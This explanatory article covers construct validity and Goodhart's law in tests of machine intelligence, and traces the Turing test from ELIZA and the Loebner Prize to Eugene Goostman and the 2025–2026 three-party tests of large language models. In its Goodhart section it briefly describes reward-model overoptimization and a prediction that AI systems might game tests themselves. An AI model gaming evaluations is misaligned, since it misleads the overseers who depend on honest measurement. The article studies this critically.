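# When passing a test of machine intelligence stops showing the intended capability

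## How a test stands in for intelligence, and how a pass can mislead

A test of machine intelligence is a procedure for deciding whether a computer system has a capability people associate with the mind, such as common sense or mathematical reasoning. The best known is the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Since then, researchers have written puzzle sets and mathematics exams, forecasters have made bets with agreed rules, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have put thresholds for dangerous capabilities into their safety policies. An announcement that AI has reached human level usually rests on a result from one of these tests. So does the larger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities,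 though definitions differ.

Intelligence can't be measured directly, so a tester has to pick something countable and treat the count as a sign of intelligence as a whole. Most disputes over whether a machine "really" passed a test are about whether the count can stand in for intelligence in this way. Psychologists had the same disputes about testing people long before computers took any tests.

### From driving to a driving test

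A licensing authority wants to know whether a person can drive safely over the next fifty years, including at night, in sleet, when tired, and with children fighting in the back seat. No examiner can observe all of that, so the examiner sits beside the candidate for about half an hour on roads near the test centre, marks faults on a form, and passes anyone who makes few enough.

In this example, safe driving is what psychologists call the construct, the capability or trait that a test aims to measure but that nobody can observe directly. The half-hour drive, the fault form and the pass mark make up the operationalization, the concrete procedure that stands in for the construct.

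A driving test checks only a small part of what driving requires. People accept it largely because of what they already know about the candidates. A seventeen-year-old who can pull out of a junction can almost certainly also tell a pedestrian from a postbox, and knows that a child may run into the road after a ball. The examiner never checks for this knowledge, but applicants hardly ever lack it.

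A machine taking the same test lacks that background. A self-driving car might drive every route near the test centre without a fault and still have nothing in it that connects balls with children. Anyone who writes an examination for people leaves out whatever they can take for granted in a human candidate, and a machine may lack exactly those things.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a score as a measure of the construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before they release a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It starts from the cases where the older method failed. That method was to correlate the test with a criterion, an outside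 result that the tester cares about. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks, for example, needs only to know that the scores predict good work. But for a trait like intelligence or anxiety, no single outside result is good enough to serve as the standard. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient is a fallible sample of behaviour, much like the test itself.

In such cases, Cronbach and Meehl argued, the tester has to rely on a nomological network, their term for the set of laws, often rough and statistical, that tie a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They gave the example of an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweaty palms. It is not enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because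 X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

More findings are needed to choose between the ambition and anxiety theories. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but barely correlates with social class or career aims. These results would, for now, support the anxiety theory and count against the ambition theory. Cronbach and Meehl held that a tester can adopt a construct but never show that it is correct.

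They also wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, rather than a yes-or-no verdict on whether a test "is valid". If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. Together, these figures put that share between 36% and 84%.

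According to the 1955 paper, a test can become more trusted than the judgments that first supported it. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Decades later, when a child scored 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score. So the fact that a machine seems dim to people does not by itself refute a test it has passed. But psychologists had come to trust the Binet scale because its scores were related to much else besides teachers' opinions, and a new benchmark lacks that evidence.

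Cronbach and Meehl argue that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network of laws that defines it. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. People who disagree about what "general intelligence" covers have the same problem, and no test score will resolve their disagreement.

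### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Forty years later another psychologist, Messick, gave the standard account of how scores go wrong. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two threats. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it aims to measure, as the driving test leaves out night and ice. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the test aims to measure. Messick thought both were present in every assessment, so finding some of either does not by itself discredit a disputed result. That depends on how much there is and whether it could explain the result.

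Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Pupils who know the history but read badly lose marks on a history paper written in difficult English, which Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores through stray clues in a question's wording or material that some candidates already know, as when a sight-reading test uses a piece the pianist has played for years.

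Both problems have close parallels in AI. Contamination is like the pianist's case, and it makes a test easier because test items, or near copies of them, appear in the text a model learned from. Poor elicitation makes a test harder. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and a capable system can fail when they do too little of it. Critics of AI hype tend to look for what made a test easier and enthusiasts for what made it harder, but a fair reading has to look for both.

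Making the test more lifelike does not remove the problem. Messick pointed out that realistic simulations are full of contextual cues, some of which let a candidate succeed without the skill in question. A tester also has time for only a few long, realistic tasks, which cover little of the construct. It can even be unclear what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers adopted as a standard.

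Messick also insisted that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. Testers have to check each time whether that meaning holds for a new population. The driving-test example raises the same worry, since computer programs are very different from human test-takers.

### From a score to a decision

Several steps lead from a mark on an answer sheet to a decision, and the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing them out so that each can be checked against its own evidence. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences. Scoring turns an observed performance into a number. Generalisation takes that number to reflect how the candidate performs in the test setting as a whole, beyond the particular items used. Extrapolation takes it to reflect performance in the real world. The last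 inference, implications, applies the score to a decision.

Generalisation and extrapolation are easy to confuse, and many overblown claims involve this confusion. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, which concerns school-style qualifications, gives Kane's terms for the two ranges of tasks involved. The "universe of generalisation" is the range of tasks the assessment might reasonably have set, given its syllabus. The "target domain" is every possible task that draws on the trait, and the universe of generalisation is only a part of it.

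Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 competition problems correctly, and its developer concludes that the model can take over a research mathematician's routine work.

- Scoring: did the grader mark the answers properly, or accept correct final numbers that followed from bad arguments?
- Generalisation: would the model get about 90 on a fresh hundred of the same kind? Contamination breaks the chain here, because a model that has seen the answers will do worse on new problems.
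- Extrapolation: research problems arrive without a guarantee that they have a short answer, or any answer. Does success at the one kind go with success at the other?
- Implications: even if it does, is the error rate low enough that nobody need check the work?

If any link fails, the decision has no support, however good the other links are. A laboratory can test the first two links carefully and still provide no evidence for the third, which matters most to anyone outside the laboratory. The third link needs predictive evidence, which is a record of how well scores forecast performance beyond the test. For a driving test, that record would cover new drivers' accidents in the years after they pass.

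### Borsboom's objection

Some theorists think this apparatus has lost sight of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, validity does not come in degrees, and it does not depend on whether anyone has gathered evidence for it.

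Borsboom argues, against Cronbach and Meehl, that a network of correlations rarely identifies a single trait. Many traits correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, so defining intelligence as whatever has those correlations does little to distinguish it from the others. He also argues that even a strong correlation is not measurement. In a thunderstorm, the loudness of the thunder and the brightness of the lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the size of the discharge and its distance, but a microphone recording the thunder does not measure light.

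The obvious objection is that this definition states what would have to be true, but not how a tester could find out whether it is. Borsboom and colleagues accept this when they emphasize what exists over how anyone comes to know it. In practice, the camps look for much the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people work through a test, and described a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind the answers might provide the most illuminating evidence.

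The causal view helps with two difficult questions about machines. The first is whether "general intelligence" names a single attribute in a computer system. In people, different abilities tend to be correlated; if a machine's are not, a general test may have nothing to measure. The second is what happens to a useful correlation when conditions change. Someone who judges storms by the sound from a microphone will do fine until the microphone is moved behind thick glass. Similarly, a score that tracks a capability only because the two have usually occurred together will stop tracking it once somebody finds a way to produce one without the other, and people who build AI systems have a strong incentive to look for one.

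### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, a chief adviser to the Bank of England, described this effect in monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart as writing that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to McIntyre (2000), this happens in finance because institutions can easily devise new types of asset. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about auditing and examinations in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, quotes it from a 1997 paper.

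Goodhart's law is too strong as a slogan, and it does not distinguish between several mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

The regressional kind can occur without cheating. Whenever a measure matches the goal imperfectly, picking the top scorers also picks errors that happened to raise their scores. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are not the best players.

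Extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes a test score into a range where its usual relation to the intended capability no longer holds. For example, if people who score higher on a vocabulary test also tend to reason better, that relation was observed only across the range of human vocabularies. It may not hold for a system trained on every dictionary.

In the causal kind, the measure and the goal share a common cause, so raising one does not improve the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training AI systems against an automatic judge of quality, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but training against a judge that has learned to reward length will produce longer answers that are no better.

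Adversarial failure is deliberate gaming of the test. A company may do this by training its model on last year's questions, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted that AI systems themselves might one day be able to game tests too.

How much harm the pressure does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the effect is very weak. For example, if G and ξ are independent, normally distributed and vary equally, a system that scores ten points above average is, on average, five points better than average at the real goal, and one that scores twenty points above average is ten points better. High scores overstate how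 good a system is, but higher-scoring systems are still better on average.

If the discrepancy between the measure M and the goal G follows a power law, in which extremely large values are fairly common, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the relation between M and G reverses among the top scores, so that higher M goes with lower G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where goal and discrepancy are not independent, and sorts the effects by strength. Optimizing for a test therefore does not always ruin it, but whoever publishes a benchmark seldom knows how its errors will behave at scores that no system has yet reached.

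Coaching pupils for a test is an everyday example of this problem. Cronbach and Meehl cite a good rule for it from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, which can apply to machines as well as pupils. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and their schoolwork, the test is a sound measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure.

### What a pass is worth: an illustrative calculation

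A hypothetical example shows how a pass can mislead. Suppose an observer gives a system a 20% chance of having some capability before it takes a test that 90% of capable systems and 5% of incapable ones pass. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are capable and 180 of them pass, while 800 are incapable and 40 of them pass. Capable systems account for 180 of the 220 passes, so a pass raises the observer's estimate from 20% to about 82%.

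Now let the builders learn how to get through without the capability, by whatever route, until 60% of incapable systems pass.

| Out of 1,000 systems | Before builders learn the test | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems that pass | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Incapable systems that pass | 40 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
| Chance that a system which passed is capable | about 82% | about 27% |

The test has not changed, and a winning transcript could be the same word for word, but a pass now raises the observer's confidence only from 20% to about 27%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which has dropped from 18 (90 divided by 5) to 1.5 (90 divided by 60). At a ratio of 1, a pass would provide no information.

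A fail keeps much more of its value as evidence than a pass does. Under the second set of numbers, 340 systems fail and 20 of them are capable, so a fail still lowers the probability that a system is capable from 20% to about 6%. A test can still help rule systems out after a pass has stopped proving anything, at least if the testers made a proper effort to elicit the capability.

An observer's conclusion also depends on how confident they were before the test. An observer who began at 5% would reach only about 49% after a pass on the original, unspoiled test, while one who began at 50% would reach about 95%. Two reasonable people can therefore watch the same demonstration and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

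A second test can repair the damage. If the systems that passed the spoiled test take a new one that their builders have never seen and that only 5% of incapable systems pass, the share of capable systems among those that pass rises from 27% to about 87%. That figure assumes that whatever trick worked on the first test doesn't help on the second, and much of the work of test design goes into making that assumption true.

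### Four questions for any claimed pass

Whether a pass shows the intended capability depends on how often systems without that capability would also pass. Evaluators can't learn this rate from the pass itself, so they have to investigate it separately, using four questions.

1. What did the designers intend the test to show? Without a stated construct there is nothing for a pass to be evidence of, and supporters and critics can each supply their own afterwards.
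2. What did the testers score in practice? The rules on the day, the choice of judges, the time limit and the pass mark often differ from the version that people remember.
3. What else could have produced a pass? Contamination, stray clues, lenient judging and plain practice at the format all belong here, and the best evidence is the result of giving the test to a system that everyone agrees lacks the capability.
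4. What did the pass predict? If the capability was there, the system should afterwards have managed other things that depend on it, on tasks that nobody had prepared it for.

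## The imitation game from Turing's paper to the 2014 chatbot contest

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wanted to avoid arguing over what "thinking" means. He wrote that if ordinary usage settled the meaning, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. So he replaced the question with a party game.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart and communicate by teleprinter. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. Most people now know the game in roughly that form, with one interrogator, one hidden person and one hidden machine.

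Turing's question implies a relative pass mark. If interrogators are wrong in 40% of games between a man and a woman, a machine does well enough when they are also wrong in about 40% of games with it.

In the paper's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The imagined player takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, as a person might. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", while typing kept looks and voices out of the test. The argument depends on this breadth, because no programmer can prepare separately for every question an interrogator might ask. The questions can cover the everyday knowledge that driving examiners take for granted, or anything else a machine might lack.

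Turing admitted that the game put machines at a disadvantage. A machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person, just as a person pretending to be a machine would fail at arithmetic. Failing was therefore weak evidence that a machine couldn't think, but passing was supposed to be strong evidence that it could.

### A forecast that became a pass mark

The 30% figure comes from a different part of the paper, where Turing stated some of his own beliefs before answering objections. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per ..." of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He then defended publishing conjectures, provided the author marks them as such.

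An interrogator who tosses a coin is right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this point in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), arguing that Turing was predicting success at something much easier than the test itself. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called Turing's forecast a throwaway remark in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*.

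Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised the 2014 contest, read Turing's sentence as the rule for passing. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), they conceded that it looks like a prediction, but replied that Turing attached numbers to the game nowhere else. That may be so, but a prediction of how well machines will do by a certain date doesn't set the pass mark.

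The use of untrained judges has better support. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the interrogator with a jury that would sometimes face a man and sometimes a machine. The jurors were not to be experts on machines, and the machine had to fool "a considerable portion" of them, though Turing did not say how large a portion.

### ELIZA and the uses of a persona

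Simple programs were fooling people long before the year 2000. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. The program looked for keywords, swapped the pronouns and returned the sentence as a question, so "I am worried about my brother" might become "Why are you worried about your brother?" When nothing matched, it used a stock phrase. Shieber thinks ELIZA arguably fulfilled Turing's forecast some thirty-five years early.

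The therapist's role helped, because a therapist can answer a question with a question and never reveal any knowledge of the world. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby chose an even better role for his program PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients. That is stricter than the 30% standard, and the judges were experts. But Shieber (1994) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the result meant little, because paranoid patients are often unresponsive and the program's failures therefore looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

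### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded an annual contest, first held in Boston in November 1991. The prize committee knew that no program could succeed at Turing's game, so it changed the rules to give the programs a chance. Each player, human or machine, had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it and chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and sought people without special expertise in computing. On the day, equipment trouble cut the number of human players from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

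The ten judges ranked the six programs and two people from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were human. On average, both people ranked above every program, but five judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Three judges mistook one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, including one who reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

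By the 30% standard, a machine passed in 1991. Weintraub advertised the program as the first to pass the Turing test until the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the committee, threatened to sue.

Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as the topic, which is a style rather than a subject, so any nonsense the program produced counted as whimsy. Shieber, who had been a referee, later asked Weintraub how a judge could have unmasked the program. Weintraub made two suggestions, but the rules forbade both. One was to type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules treated as trickery.

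Shieber complained more broadly that the committee had restricted the topic of conversation without making the task any simpler. A judge asked the Shakespeare enthusiast why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether the question was about Shakespeare. Talking sensibly about one subject still requires most of the abilities needed to talk about anything. The programs got by because the rules stopped judges from testing for those abilities.

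Shieber also thought the prize came too early. He imagined a yearly prize for human flight founded in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone wins the first contest with springs on their shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs instead of working on wings.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that nobody had formally run Turing's test before, and that this alone justified the effort. He also argued that an annual prize leaves time for long-term work, and that research on springs might have been useful elsewhere, such as in giving Mozart a softer coach ride. The point about side benefits is reasonable, but an annual prize still rewards whichever program wins that year. The committee later dropped the topic limits, but programs continued to use personas. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner claimed to be a fourteen-year-old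 girl marooned on a desert island.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Warwick and Shah ran their contest at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. In most respects it was closer to Turing's game than the Loebner contest had been. Each of the 30 judges held five pairs of chats on a split screen, with a person on one side and one of five programs on the other. Judges could raise any topic as long as they were polite. Each pair of chats lasted five minutes in total, and the judge then marked each player as human, machine or unsure.

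The winning chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, writing in a second language. In the University of Reading's announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Vladimir Veselov, one of the chatbot's creators, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. The university said a program passed if it was mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time, and reported that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Warwick called it the first true pass because the conversations were unrestricted, the comparisons were simultaneous and an independent adjudicator had checked the results.

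The detailed results are weaker than the announcement. Warwick and Shah (2015) published the ten conversations behind the 33% in *Can machines think?*. Judges marked Eugene as human in six of them and were unsure in the other four. The organisers counted "unsure" as failing to make the right identification, which is a defensible reading of Turing's sentence. But only 20% of the judges mistook Eugene for a human, so the program did not meet the pass mark in the university's announcement.

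Even by the organisers' count, the chatbot passed by one judge, since fooling nine of the thirty would have given it exactly 30% when it needed more. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%.

The scoring also defeated much of the purpose of comparing the players side by side. The judges knew that each pair contained one person and one machine, yet four of the ten marked both players as human. The published verdicts suggest that if judges had to pick one player as the human, three would have picked Eugene and twenty would have picked the person. The other seven gave both players the same mark, and splitting them evenly gives Eugene about 22%. This is only a rough reconstruction, because judges who must choose might question the players differently.

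Critics focused on the persona and the time limit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a reason to welcome the news, because he had publicly bet that a machine would pass a much stricter Turing test by 2029. But in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) rejected the claim that the chatbot had passed. He argued that posing as a child with imperfect English in effect restricts the conversation, and that five minutes is short enough to fool naive judges. Kurzweil asked Eugene how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and someone added two more. Eugene replied "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the number.

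Warwick and Shah answered both points. They noted that Eugene did not reveal its character in most of the ten conversations. But four of the six judges who took it for human marked it as a non-native speaker of English, so the excuse worked whether or not Eugene stated it. On time, they said they had followed Turing's figure, but they also wrote that conversational technology was not ready for longer tests and that fooling a judge for twenty minutes would be extremely difficult. The organisers therefore expected the result to depend on the chat being short. According to Shieber, one judge estimated that there was time for only four or five exchanges with each player.

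They also objected to critics who chat with a program they already know to be a program and then declare that it obviously is one. They pointed to a team of Oxford philosophers who had found the 2008 contest easy to judge but had identified the players correctly in only five of nine tests. The objection is fair when it comes to judging whether something is a program, but knowing that Eugene is a program does not change whether it can add two marbles to two. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox is bigger than Mount Everest, it could not give a straight answer.

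Warwick and Shah eventually defended the pass by claiming less for it. They wrote that the test measures a machine's ability to communicate and was never a test of human-level intelligence. That makes the pass easier to believe, but much less of the "historic milestone in artificial intelligence" that the university had announced.

### Which changes made the game easier

Most of these changes illustrate one of Messick's two threats to validity, construct underrepresentation (something left out) or construct-irrelevant variance (something let in).

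| Change | Example | Validity threat |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed topic | Loebner Prize, 1991 | Underrepresentation |
| No trick questions | Loebner Prize, 1991 | Underrepresentation |
| Five minutes shared between two chats | Royal Society, 2014 | Underrepresentation |
| A persona that excuses mistakes | PARRY, Weintraub's program, Eugene | Irrelevant variance |
| "Unsure" counts for the machine | Royal Society, 2014 | Irrelevant variance |
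| No human alongside for comparison | Two-party formats | Irrelevant variance |
| A forecast used as the pass mark | Royal Society, 2014 | Neither: the scores stay the same, but a pass means less |

The table includes the two-party format because a judge can call every player human, and the score then reflects the judge's leniency. Warwick and Shah reported that machines did better in this format in earlier experiments, and to their credit they used the harder format in 2014. The table omits untrained judges because Turing asked for them, though they make every other weakness easier to exploit.

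The 2014 contest counted a verdict of "unsure" in the machine's favor, so a machine could earn a point without replying. This happened when a technical fault left another program, Cleverbot, silent for a whole conversation and the judge marked it "unsure".

Eugene's persona probably explains less of the 2014 result than critics suggest, though it gets most of the blame. Elbot, the runner-up, fooled 27% of the judges under the same conditions, just two fewer judges than Eugene. The five programs averaged 20%. Hardly anyone believed that these chatbots could think, so their scores show roughly how often a system without that capability gets past a judge under these rules. The 30% pass mark was not far above that rate.

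### Two philosophical objections

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block asked whether even a perfect performance would prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test of that length just by looking up its replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often regard this as a decisive objection.

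Ned Block's example of a machine that looks up its replies in a table of sensible conversations refutes the claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to the philosopher James Moor's view that the game is a way of gathering evidence. Suppose the interrogator could type any of a million sensible messages at each turn, which is surely too low. Five turns would then allow 10³⁰ different conversations, and nobody could build the table. A machine that gets through a long, open conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block could reply that practical limits are irrelevant because his example is about what intelligence is. That is true, but it matters little to someone judging a real machine. Short contests provide weaker evidence, because a program with a few thousand canned lines and a good excuse for changing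 the subject may last five minutes.

Block also complained that the test relies on fooling people, who are easy to fool. ELIZA is still the standard evidence. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), interrogators judged ELIZA to be human 23% of the time, many of them because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One remedy is to include a program like ELIZA in every contest to show how much of a score comes from gullibility.

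Harnad argued that the test requires a machine to have the full verbal capacity of a person, indistinguishable from a real pen-pal for a lifetime if necessary, and that it had never been about fooling anyone. Eugene Goostman fails that standard, but no organiser can run a test that lasts a lifetime. Organisers of a real contest therefore need evidence that the conversations they sampled are representative of those a longer test would include.

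## The three-party Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

Eugene Goostman got through five minutes of chat by posing as a child, which gave it an excuse for weak answers. A large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer nearly anything a judge asks sensibly. Researchers started running Turing tests again once LLMs became widely available.

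Many of the early experiments used the two-party format, in which a judge talks to a single player and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises two of them. In an online game, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and they recognised the bots only 60% of the time. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with various prompts. With the best prompt, judges took it for human in 49.7% of games, well below the 66% for real people.

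The three-party game makes the score easier to interpret. The judge has to decide which of two players is human, so a machine that judges can't tell from a person should win half its games.

### A thousand five-minute games

Jones and Bergen posted their first three-party results as a preprint in March 2025. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026, together with a longer replication, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. Judges saw both conversations side by side, had up to five minutes, and then had to name one player as the human. They could not answer "unsure", which had counted in the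 machines' favour in 2014.

Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses before running the study, so they couldn't choose a flattering pass mark afterwards. They analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, about four questions and four answers, which is no deeper than the chats at the Royal Society.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that received only the basic prompt.

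A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge chose it over the real person.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

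The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The undergraduates were better than the Prolific workers at identifying every system, perhaps because they could quiz each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

### Why failing to beat chance proves little

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges did not pick out the real person significantly more often than chance. Under this rule, a system can pass just because the experiment was too small or too sloppy to detect a difference.

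GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt, for example, won 32 of 76 games (42%) among the Prolific workers. It passed with that group under the rule because 42% is not significantly below half. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 53%, so the judges may well have been able to spot it better than chance. If the win rate had stayed at 42% over ten times as many games, GPT-4.5 would have clearly failed. An experimenter who wanted a pass could therefore get one by running very few games.

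Careless judging causes the same problem. If every judge clicked at random, every system would win about half its games and pass. The experiment included ELIZA to detect this. Judges chose the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most of them were paying attention. But this is a fairly low bar, since judges who could usually spot a program from the 1960s might still have missed something subtler.

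A win rate well above 50% is much better evidence, because neither inattention nor a small sample is likely to produce it. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games and beat chance with both the undergraduates and the Prolific workers. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, because it beat chance only with the Prolific workers.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is too often for a machine that is supposed to be indistinguishable from a person. A judge who knew about this result could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen raise a version of this objection and reply that if two real people competed, one of them would also come across as more human. That seems a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but "indistinguishable" is still the wrong word. The judges preferred GPT-4.5 to the actual people because it fitted their idea of a person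 better. The people had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have kept up if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The obvious complaint about the first two studies was the time limit, so Jones and Bergen ran a third with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games of fifteen minutes each. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

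With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the human players was borderline significant.

GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its five-minute games with Prolific workers, but the extra time may not explain the drop to 59%, because the model had also changed. LLaMa and ELIZA are a better comparison because they played in both versions. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Chance could easily explain either drop, but both are in the direction that critics of short games would expect. The replication is good evidence that LLaMa can hold up in fifteen-minute games, but only weak evidence that the extra time makes no difference.

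### What the judges asked about

Turing's case for the game depends on the breadth of the questions. The judges in these experiments could ask about anything, but they mostly made small talk. In 61% of the five-minute games they asked about things like the other player's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most games contained nothing like Turing's sonnet, sum or chess problem.

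The reasons judges gave for their verdicts follow the same pattern. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%), and far less often cited knowledge and reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who picked a player as the human because it didn't know something, even though the test is meant to measure intelligence.

If the 2025 test was meant to measure intelligence, it greatly underrepresented that construct, because the judges seldom asked hard questions. They were allowed to ask them, whereas the Loebner committee had to forbid such questions in 1991.

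The comparison systems provide even stronger evidence, because their scores didn't reflect the difference in their intellectual ability. GPT-4o, which can write working computer programs and explain calculus, won 21% of its games, while ELIZA, which can do neither, won 23%.

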